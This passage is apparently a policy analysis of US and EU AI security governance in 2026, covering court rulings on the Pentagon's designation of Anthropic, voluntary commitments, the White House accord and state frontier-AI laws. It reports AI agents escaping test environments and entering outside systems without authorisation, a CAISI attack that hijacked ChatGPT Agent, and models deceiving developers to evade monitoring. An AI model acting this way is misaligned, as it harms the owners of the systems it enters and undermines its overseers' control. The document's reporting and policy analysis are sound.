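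| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because the law concerns sabotage by an adversary | Yes, because it could manipulate the model, whatever its motives |
| Did the Pentagon retaliate against its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because the contract talks had failed |
| Could the Pentagon act before hearing Anthropic? | No | Yes, because of wartime urgency |
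| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The courts were applying different laws, and the D.C. Circuit judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). However, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, finds that the two courts gave inconsistent accounts of why Hegseth acted.

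For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Other agencies can still use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

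The Pentagon has a good argument for changing suppliers. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the vendor means no harm. The California judge, Rita Lin, accepted that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes. She objected to the further punishment, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, which the law didn't authorise.

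The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to many companies besides Anthropic. Every developer trains its own model and could in theory build in restrictions that the Pentagon dislikes. If that ability is enough to justify a designation, the Pentagon could designate almost any developer.

### Can a company say no?

A company may agree to a voluntary request because it fears what officials could do later, even if nobody threatens it. Suppose a developer earns $20 million a day from a model, and the delay from giving the government early access would cost it $10 million. An 18-day suspension would cost it 18 × $20 million = $360 million. If refusing raises the chance of a suspension by more than 10 ÷ 360, or about 3 percentage points, the developer can expect to lose less by agreeing.

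These figures are invented, but the real sums are large too. Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. It told the D.C. Circuit that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had reason to estimate high because it was arguing its case in court. But a much smaller loss could ruin a start-up whose main customer is a single agency, and the start-up might not survive long enough to win in court.

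A company with no government contracts has less to lose from a designation but is just as exposed to export controls. On 30 June, after Commerce had lifted the controls, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners would get Mythos 5.

There is apparently no public case of officials punishing a developer for declining a test before release. Cooperation also did not protect Anthropic, which had worked with the government for weeks before launch to test Fable's safeguards. A developer has less reason to take part in testing if it expects the same treatment either way.

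Informal pressure is also hard for outsiders to detect. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 around the time Fable returned. OpenAI may have been worried about the model, a letter from Commerce, or both.

### Did the government have to act quickly?

If officials sincerely believed that criminals or foreign spies could soon use Fable for serious attacks, waiting for a new law or a public consultation would have been unreasonable. Suspending a model that runs on its developer's servers can also be undone, while the damage from a successful attack on a hospital or power company may be permanent.

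But export controls were a poor tool for this danger. Under their terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a German security team lost access. The letter stopped American criminals only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. It also cut off defenders' access to Mythos 5 for two weeks.

The need for speed doesn't explain the lack of reasons either. Officials could have described the technique in the letter or asked Anthropic to pause Fable voluntarily for a few days. The four House members asked whether anyone had tried this. Based on the public evidence, the government had reason to talk urgently with Anthropic, but it hasn't shown that a shutdown was justified.

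### What happens to trust?

Hersman, the former defence official who proposed an AI threat fusion center, calls the episode a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went. She thinks the government's control seemed punitive and arbitrary, and wants routine channels in place before the next crisis.

The suspension could discourage the reporting that AI security depends on. Amazon's researchers reported a weakness, as a good partner should, and hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product. Another company in their position might tell only the developer, or wait until it was certain. A less honest one might exaggerate a flaw in a rival's model. The 2015 Act limits the government's use of shared threat data for regulation, but it may not cover a jailbreak like this one.

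Anthropic's cooperation with the government increased after the suspension, but this may be only weak evidence against Hersman's view, because the company made its promises while Commerce was deciding whether to let it sell its best product. A better measure would be whether companies report bad news about their own models when nobody is pressing them.

### A narrow power to suspend a model

Anthropic wants government to be able to stop a release, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" and has the same rules for every frontier developer. The House members asked what evidence Commerce needs, whether it holds other models to the same standard, whether the developer gets a chance to fix the problem, and what would end the restriction. A law creating such a process would probably have to settle these questions.

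Suppose Congress let Commerce suspend a model immediately for 14 days. Commerce would have to give written reasons within a day, with any secret details going to company staff who hold clearances, and it would have to persuade a judge to extend the suspension. Under this rule, Anthropic could have shown the judge its tests of eight other models in June. Without an extension, the suspension would have ended on June 26, only four days before Commerce withdrew the controls. More importantly, Anthropic would have known the charge from the start, and other developers could have seen what standard they had to meet.

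An automatic end date matters because ordinary appeals are slow and judges are cautious about national security. Lin first blocked the Pentagon's designation on 26 March, about three weeks after Hegseth signed it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The June suspension lasted less time than that. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the other designation, reasoning that one company's financial loss mattered less than the military's choices during a war.

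Written safeguards can also fail if nobody enforces them. The law in the California case required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Lin found nothing in the record about which alternatives the Pentagon had considered.

Congress would also have to stop officials from using other powers to bypass the new law. If the law had strict limits but Commerce could still send an export letter, officials in a hurry would probably send the letter. Kessler told the committee he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". Some libertarians would argue that a convenient power to suspend models would tempt officials to use it often. The short time limit and the need to convince a judge would reduce that risk but not remove it.

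### When officials need the company

Close partnership can also make government too reluctant to act. Lin cites news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, started using Mythos in April, weeks after the Pentagon called Anthropic a security risk. Officials who rely on a model to defend their networks have a reason to keep it running, even if they learn something worrying about it.

Testers may come to depend on companies too. Anthropic has promised to place technical staff alongside government evaluators, provide a "significant compute allocation" for their work and contribute testing tools. CAISI has $10 million a year and would benefit from the help. But if it can't run its tests without a developer's computers, it may hesitate to publish a result that would anger that developer. The developer's tools may also miss the problems that the developer missed.

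Depending on a company doesn't always stop the government from acting against it. In 2026, the government acted twice against Anthropic, even though it wanted the company's models. But Anthropic had quarrelled publicly with the administration, so this case is weak evidence of how officials would treat a developer they got on with.

Some proposals made for other reasons would help here. The federally funded research centres that Mingyan Liu wants as outside assessors don't rely on AI companies for money. Buying from several developers would let an agency switch off one model without losing all its defences. The NSA now both uses models and judges them, and it would make sense to separate those roles. A law that required officials to explain a suspension in writing could also require them to tell Congress when testers find a serious danger and officials decide to do nothing.

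## Has voluntary cooperation made AI companies more secure?

Voluntary cooperation has probably made AI companies somewhat more secure, but outsiders can't tell by how much. The large developers have joined voluntary schemes and kept many of their promises, and government testers have found flaws that a company then fixed. But companies have published little about how they protect model weights, and in 2026 several developers' AI agents got into outside systems without permission.

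### What would count as evidence?

A voluntary scheme has worked if companies joined it, did what they promised, and became harder to attack or less likely to cause harm as a result. Outsiders can easily check whether a company joined, and can sometimes check whether it kept its promises, if the promises were clear enough. They know least about the most important question, which is whether the scheme reduced the risk of attack or harm.

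Repeating the same measurement would give better evidence. Suppose a government red team tries to reach a developer's model weights every year, and needs three weeks in 2026 and ten weeks in 2027. If the team was at least as skilled the second time, the defences have probably improved. But the developer might have improved them anyway, because its model had become more valuable. To credit the scheme with the improvement, we would have to compare the developer with a similar one that hadn't joined, and few such developers exist. State and EU laws now require some of the same steps, which makes it harder to tell what the voluntary schemes achieved.

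Apparently nobody has published measurements like these, so most of the evidence is about signatures and promises.

### Lessons from other industries

Mitch and colleagues at RAND looked for lessons in American industries that have had security rules for longer. They conducted 17 interviews, reviewed earlier research and compared the rules for chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified contracts, other sensitive defence information, cloud services, health records and payment cards. They count seven sets of rules rather than these eight, perhaps because they exclude cloud services, which are missing from a later table.

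They concluded that a security regime needs four things:

- a body in charge with enough authority, staff and expertise
- clear security requirements
- a way to check whether organisations meet them
- a way to make organisations comply, such as fines, loss of a contract or bad publicity

Where one of these was weak, fewer organisations complied and more gaps in security remained.

The federal programme for chemical plants, which lapsed in 2023, was binding. It covered plants that held certain quantities of dangerous chemicals and set 18 goals, such as deterring theft and controlling access. Each plant wrote its own security plan, which officials reviewed. This let a university laboratory protect one building instead of fencing off its campus. But a 2020 government review found that the Department of Homeland Security hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for the plants in more than ten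 years.

The payment card industry's own rules are more detailed than the chemical ones because shops, banks and payment processors all handle much the same data. A firm can use a different security measure if it shows it meets the same goal.

Card companies suffer from fraud themselves, whereas a chemical leak mainly harms the neighbours. Theft of model weights is more like a chemical leak, so the card industry's experience only weakly supports leaving developers to protect their own weights.

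### RAND's ratings

Mitch and colleagues used these lessons to rate the four approaches on their spectrum.

| Approach | Security | Compliance | Sparing industry any burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with collaboration | Low | Low | High |

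Self-regulation with collaboration, the option closest to current US policy, does worst on security and compliance. It ties with industry certification for the best rating on burden, but the study's text ranks self-regulation first because it places no obligations on companies.

The ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and they follow largely from how each approach is designed. For example, government-enforced standards score high on compliance because they would cover every high-risk developer and carry penalties. It is sensible to expect high compliance under those conditions, but the rating is not based on observed compliance.

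The low rating for collaboration has the weakest support. All the case studies cover regimes that enforce security rules, so none directly tests voluntary cooperation between companies and government. The interviews mostly covered where AI companies struggle and how government could help them, not whether earlier help had worked. Mitch and colleagues also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies, and some officials were reluctant to take part during the change of administration in early 2025.

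### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful check on AI companies' promises. It scores the 16 companies that signed the Biden administration's voluntary commitments, 15 in 2023 and Apple in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

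Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%.

The 16 companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, which three of the 30 questions covered. That is about 8 of the 48 available points, all of which went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero.

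A zero doesn't prove that a company's security is bad. Only one of the eight commitments involved reporting to the public, and a full description of a company's defences would help thieves. Some signatories barely develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The July 2023 version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so a company that never built one could have kept some of its promises without taking any action.

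High scores are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues can show that OpenAI published evidence of testing its models, but not whether it would have tested them without the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Membership may have helped, or companies that already took these risks seriously may have been more likely to join.

The commitments included no way to monitor whether companies kept them. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report after six months on what they did for each promise and what they changed because of it. This would take little effort, and much of the report would reveal nothing useful to a thief.

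### Promises that companies can drop

Some promises are hard to check even when they include a number. OpenAI pledged at least 20% of its computing resources to safety. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher there, claimed that the company hadn't kept its pledge, and chief executive Sam Altman then reaffirmed the pledge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. An outsider would need OpenAI's internal records and an agreed definition of safety work to determine whether the company had kept it.

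A company can also withdraw a promise. In October 2024 Anthropic said it would delay a model's release if tests showed the model coming close to certain dangerous capabilities, such as giving significant help with a biological weapon, until it had contained the risk (Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*). In February 2026 the company removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

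We would expect this if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, had warned in the Mint article that without hard constraints, companies could easily talk themselves into cutting safety work short to stay in the race. Anthropic's original pledge was voluntary, so nothing stopped the company from changing it when the race became closer.

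But a company that drops a pledge may still show restraint. Six weeks later, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected defenders instead. No law required that, and the company gave up sales by doing it. Without a firm promise, though, outsiders can't count on such restraint in advance.

### A flaw that government testers found

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one of the few public cases in which voluntary testing led directly to better security. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf, and found two unknown flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. The testers then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI agent, and this attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have used it to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the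 user on other websites. OpenAI says the collaboration led to fixes.

OpenAI had a reason to present its work with government favourably, but a company is unlikely to invent serious flaws in its own product. The attack took expertise in both ordinary hacking and AI, which outside testers can add. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so customers may already have been exposed.

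One success doesn't show how common such successes are, and the public doesn't know how many of CAISI's other evaluations led to a fix.

### The incidents of 2026

The strongest evidence against the voluntary approach is that AI agents repeatedly got into other people's systems in 2026. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models accessed outside systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models exceeded their limits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

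All three companies had signed the 2023 commitments, which included testing models for hacking skills and for their ability to control other systems. Signing wasn't enough to prevent the incidents. Some happened during the testing that voluntary schemes encourage, because the companies hadn't properly sealed off the test environments.

A count of incidents can still mislead. Suppose a company's agents break into outside systems twice in a year when they carry out 1 million tasks, and six times the next year, when they carry out 10 million. The rate has fallen from 2 per million tasks to 0.6, but outsiders have suffered three times as many break-ins. The count may also have risen because the company got better at detecting break-ins. And a company that reports every incident will look worse than one that reports none. We can conclude from these incidents that safeguards failed, but not whether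 they would have failed more often without voluntary cooperation.

A company's behavior after an incident is easier to judge. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI let outside evaluators investigate, and they published their findings in August, so the public didn't have to rely on OpenAI's own account. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack by then.

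OpenAI was slower to report its agents' access to an Australian government website, in a case involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It learned of the access in August but didn't tell Australia until 10 September, between ten days and almost six weeks later. OpenAI may have needed time to work out what its agents had done, but even an incomplete early warning would have let the Australians start checking their records.

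The Hugging Face reviews show that voluntary cooperation can produce a detailed public account. The main weakness of voluntary cooperation, as the Medicare case shows, is that the company that caused the problem decides when to tell the victim.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (also called SpaceXAI). The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

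1. Controls inside the company monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from accessing outside systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the auditors and internal teams.

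The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* compares this arrangement to the checks that banks and public companies use, in which managers aren't the only ones who judge their own controls. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The four things that RAND found necessary provide a useful way to compare it with the 2023 commitments.

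| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Body in charge | None with the job of monitoring the promises | No supervising agency, but a White House task force has met the signatories |
| Requirements | Often vague | Four layers of control, but no detailed technical standards |
| Checks | Outside testing of models, but no check on the promises | An outside auditor for each company |
| Enforcement | None | None |

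The accord is a real improvement on checks but only a small one on requirements. It is also narrower, leaving out topics such as watermarks and climate research. It may change less than it appears to, because OpenAI had already turned its safety committee into an independent board committee with the power to delay releases, according to Tweakers' Dutch report *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Before signing, Anthropic and OpenAI had also promised to bring in outside evaluators.

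The accord's largest effect may have been on the government. Officials had distrusted the leading evaluators, partly because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience" (Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). The accord endorses such assessments and suggests that writing the four layers into law may eventually make sense.

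### What has followed the accord

The signatories met members of the White House task force on 3 December and agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but they don't determine how good the controls have to be.

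Two AI companies have agreed to give evaluators unusually deep access. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has six people working inside Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
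|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors have, but no customer data or details of model design | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings | Two public reports |
| Redactions | Narrow ones, which METR may publicly question | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Talking to staff | METR has asked developers to allow private interviews | Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently |

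OpenAI has also signed agreements with METR and two other evaluators, Transluce and Goodfire. It says these agreements support its commitments under the accord. But thezvi, an AI blog, points out that Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, and that the November agreements fall short of this. Anthropic's other evaluators also get less favorable terms than METR. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

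The companies choose their own evaluators, which limits how independent the evaluators can be. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI at first wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic later made some concessions.

Evaluators also need employees to speak freely. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but if other employees believe the two, they may tell evaluators less.

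Nobody has settled what an auditor must be able to do, either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it could gain from stricter rules about who may do this work. Her question is still fair, because the accord doesn't name any auditors and, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*, doesn't specify a single testing method.

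Even a fully independent auditor would face technical limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that test results may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in other settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Auditors can more easily check whether a company's alarms work, or whether it closed a gap after the last incident. These checks are modest, but they address problems close to those that occurred in 2026.

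### Are voluntary schemes too young to judge?

Supporters can reasonably say it is too early to judge. The accord was less than ten weeks old when the signatories met in December, and its first deadlines hadn't passed. CAISI's testing agreements date only from 2024, and companies and agencies need time to build trust.

This is a good defence of the accord but a weaker defence of the 2023 commitments, because companies had more than three years to carry those out. The electricity industry also shows the risk of waiting too long. After a 1965 blackout cut off more than 30 million people, a government investigation recommended voluntary reliability measures. Not every company followed them, but no law made reliability standards enforceable until forty years later, after an even larger blackout.

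A second reply is that binding rules often fail too, and Mitch and colleagues found plenty of examples. American health privacy law covers more than a million organisations, but the office that enforces it at one point had only 60 investigators, or one for every 16,000 or more organisations. For years it relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found many lacked basic safeguards. The Pentagon let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, and a 2019 audit found that some hadn't even set up multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win work.

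These failures show that a legal duty isn't enough, but not that voluntary schemes work better. In both cases the rules were binding but weakly checked, and security gaps came to light once someone independent looked. That supports the accord's emphasis on outside auditors. It also suggests that an auditor's access and freedom to publish may matter as much as whether the scheme is voluntary.

Frontier AI has very few developers to check, which is one advantage over health care. A team of 60 investigators could assign ten people to each of the accord's six signatories.

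## When are binding rules needed?

The case for a binding rule is strongest where a company loses by cooperating, outsiders can't tell whether it cooperates, and a single refusal could do great harm. Reporting the theft of model weights meets all three conditions, while sharing ordinary threat data doesn't. California, New York and Illinois have passed narrow binding laws for the largest developers, and the EU has a broader law with much larger fines.

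### The case for broad regulation

Supporters of broad regulation point out that AI already hurts people when no hacker is involved, and that securing model weights does not prevent these harms. The Institute for Law & AI lists lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides, and sentencing software that judges use despite concerns about racial bias. It also describes a company that copied billions of face images from the internet without consent, whose database American police had searched nearly a million times by 2023.

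Compensating people after they are harmed often fails too. Suppose a biased hiring tool costs each of 100,000 applicants $200. Their losses total $20 million, but few applicants would hire a lawyer over $200, and most would never learn why the employer rejected them. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, a system that relies on lawsuits tends to undercompensate people who can't afford lawyers and groups whose members each lose only a little. A general duty on developers and employers would protect those people before anyone had to sue.

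Supporters also argue that narrow rules miss dangerous systems. The American state laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the laws would not cover the new model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) states that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

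Finally, the companies with the most to hide disclose the least under a voluntary scheme. California's legislators found that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but that not all reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. New York's legislators made almost the same finding. A regulator with legal powers can demand the same information from every developer and punish false answers.

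These arguments don't all support the same law. Discrimination and psychological harm are good reasons to regulate AI, but they don't require a single regulator or statute. The Institute for Law & AI, which takes no side on particular policies, expects that lawmakers will need many separate laws, because a law on biased decisions and a law on catastrophic risk have little in common. Someone could therefore support both narrow rules on AI security and strict rules on hiring software. The arguments about thresholds and disclosure bear more directly on security, and a narrow law has to address both.

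### The case against any binding rule now

Art Gilliland, who runs the security company Delinea, makes the opposite case in CyberScoop's *The AI security race needs accountability, not overregulation*. He cites Anthropic's decision to delay the wide release of Mythos as proof that companies can act responsibly without being ordered to. He also argues that many compliance regimes lead organisations to satisfy the requirements instead of becoming secure, and that slowing American developers would help other countries catch up.

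The point about compliance is the best of these. An auditor can easily check whether a company has a written policy on model weights, but would find it much harder to check whether a skilled intruder could reach them. A company with a limited security budget may then spend it on writing policies instead of improving security. If the law also lists specific defences, companies may have to keep paying for them after attackers have switched to other methods.

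The Mythos example is weaker, because nothing obliges the next company to show the same restraint. Gilliland also wants "meaningful consequences" for companies that demonstrably harm society, but that requires a binding law. His disagreement with supporters of regulation is therefore about whether the law should apply before or after the harm occurs.

Whether binding rules are needed in advance depends on the harm. Lawmakers who act beforehand have to predict the damage and may forbid too much. If they wait, they can learn from what happens, but the first victims will already have been harmed. Gilliland's approach therefore suits many ordinary failures, but not irreversible ones such as the theft of a very capable model.

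### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom called it a blueprint for other states while there is no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of SB 53's definitions.

All three laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

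A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties apply to large developers.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration in 2027, safety framework and audits in 2028 |
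| Main duties of large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise risk assessments for each new model | The same, plus registration with the state | The same as New York, plus an annual independent audit |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

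The framework must explain how the company handles ten matters, including protecting unreleased weights and managing risks from using its models internally. The company writes the framework itself, but the state can fine it for not following it. A company can still weaken its framework, for example by removing a pledge to pause like the one Anthropic dropped in February 2026, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

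New York's law is easier to adapt. Under New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, an office in the state's financial regulator can issue rules and consider further reporting requirements without a new statute. Large developers must also register, name their main owners and pay for the office. The rewrite came after Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The rewrite also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

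Illinois is the only one of the three to require independent audits, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars an auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and bars the developer from tying payment to the result. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, but can make the auditor read documents on site without copying them. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

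The audit covers whether the developer follows the law's requirements, including its own framework, but not whether the framework is adequate. An auditor could report full compliance at a company whose framework commits it to only weak protection for its model weights. A New York bill from May 2026, *Senate Bill 10456* (New York State Senate, 2026), would address this by setting minimum standards for frameworks. A federal proposal that DLA Piper (2026) describes would have the government license and oversee the auditors.

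### What the state laws miss

The biggest gap for AI security is in what companies have to report. The theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and kept it for its own research, none of the three laws would require the developer to report the theft. This was deliberate, at least in California, where legislators narrowed some incident categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

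Most of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents would probably fall outside the definitions too, because nobody appears to have died or been hurt. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but not every break-in involves that. Developers report incidents to the state, and the laws don't require them to tell the owner of the system their agent entered.

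The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer at the $500 million threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer that earns $20 million a day would make that back in 72 minutes. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes in New York "modest". Fines for several violations would add up, however, and bad publicity and the duty to be truthful may matter more than the money.

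Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must publish a basic report on each new model and report critical incidents, but the main civil penalties apply only to large developers. This spares start-ups, as the legislators intended, but a well-funded company with little revenue and a very capable model could also ignore some of its duties without risking those penalties.

The computing threshold will cover more models as training runs grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then many of those models will probably be far behind the frontier, while some capable models trained more efficiently may fall below the threshold. California partly addresses this by requiring a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, but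 only the legislature can change them.

The law firm says the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which includes practically every major developer in the world. But collecting a fine would be much harder if the company were foreign and had no American assets.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is much broader. It bans some uses of AI and sets duties for high-risk uses such as hiring. Its rules for general-purpose models follow a separate timetable and have applied since August 2025. Every provider of such a model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data, and most must also write technical documentation.

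Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models (including by attacking them), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the models and the buildings and machines that hold them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation because of its capabilities or reach, which partly answers the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous systems.

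Companies can show that they comply with these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. A company that doesn't sign the code must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. When the code came out in July 2025, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Because the details are in a voluntary code rather than the binding Act, the EU can update them faster.

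The code deals with weight theft better than the American laws do. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if nobody is hurt. They also have to name the kinds of attacker their defences should stop, so outsiders with access to the documents can check the defences against that standard.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

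Four months of enforcement powers is too little time to judge whether the Act makes models more secure. But the Act shows that a legislature can make security a legal duty without listing every required safeguard. The drawback is that a company may not know what counts as "adequate" protection until the Commission objects to its safeguards.

### What OpenAI has asked for

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company wanted Congress to require testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation "gates" before release. The rules would depend on a model's capabilities. Some of OpenAI's own agents had recently gone rogue, and Shah (2026) reports in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that the company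 said it was worried AI could speed up its own development.

Evaluation gates would go furthest, because an evaluation that a model must pass before it goes on sale works much like a licence. The June 2026 order rules out licensing for its own voluntary framework.

Shortly before the November election, OpenAI told Axios that it would press Congress for mandatory safeguards, which it calls "speed limits", on the most powerful systems (TVN24's *Limity dla sztucznej inteligencji. Nowy plan lidera*). On 4 November, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, set out a wider agenda that included enforceable standards, public oversight and ways to shut down dangerous systems.

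Later that month the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass certain capability limits until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. He didn't say where the first limit should be, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. By 1 December Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had endorsed such limits, but they left open who would enforce them and what governments would do (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)). This proposal is therefore vaguer about enforcement than the September one.

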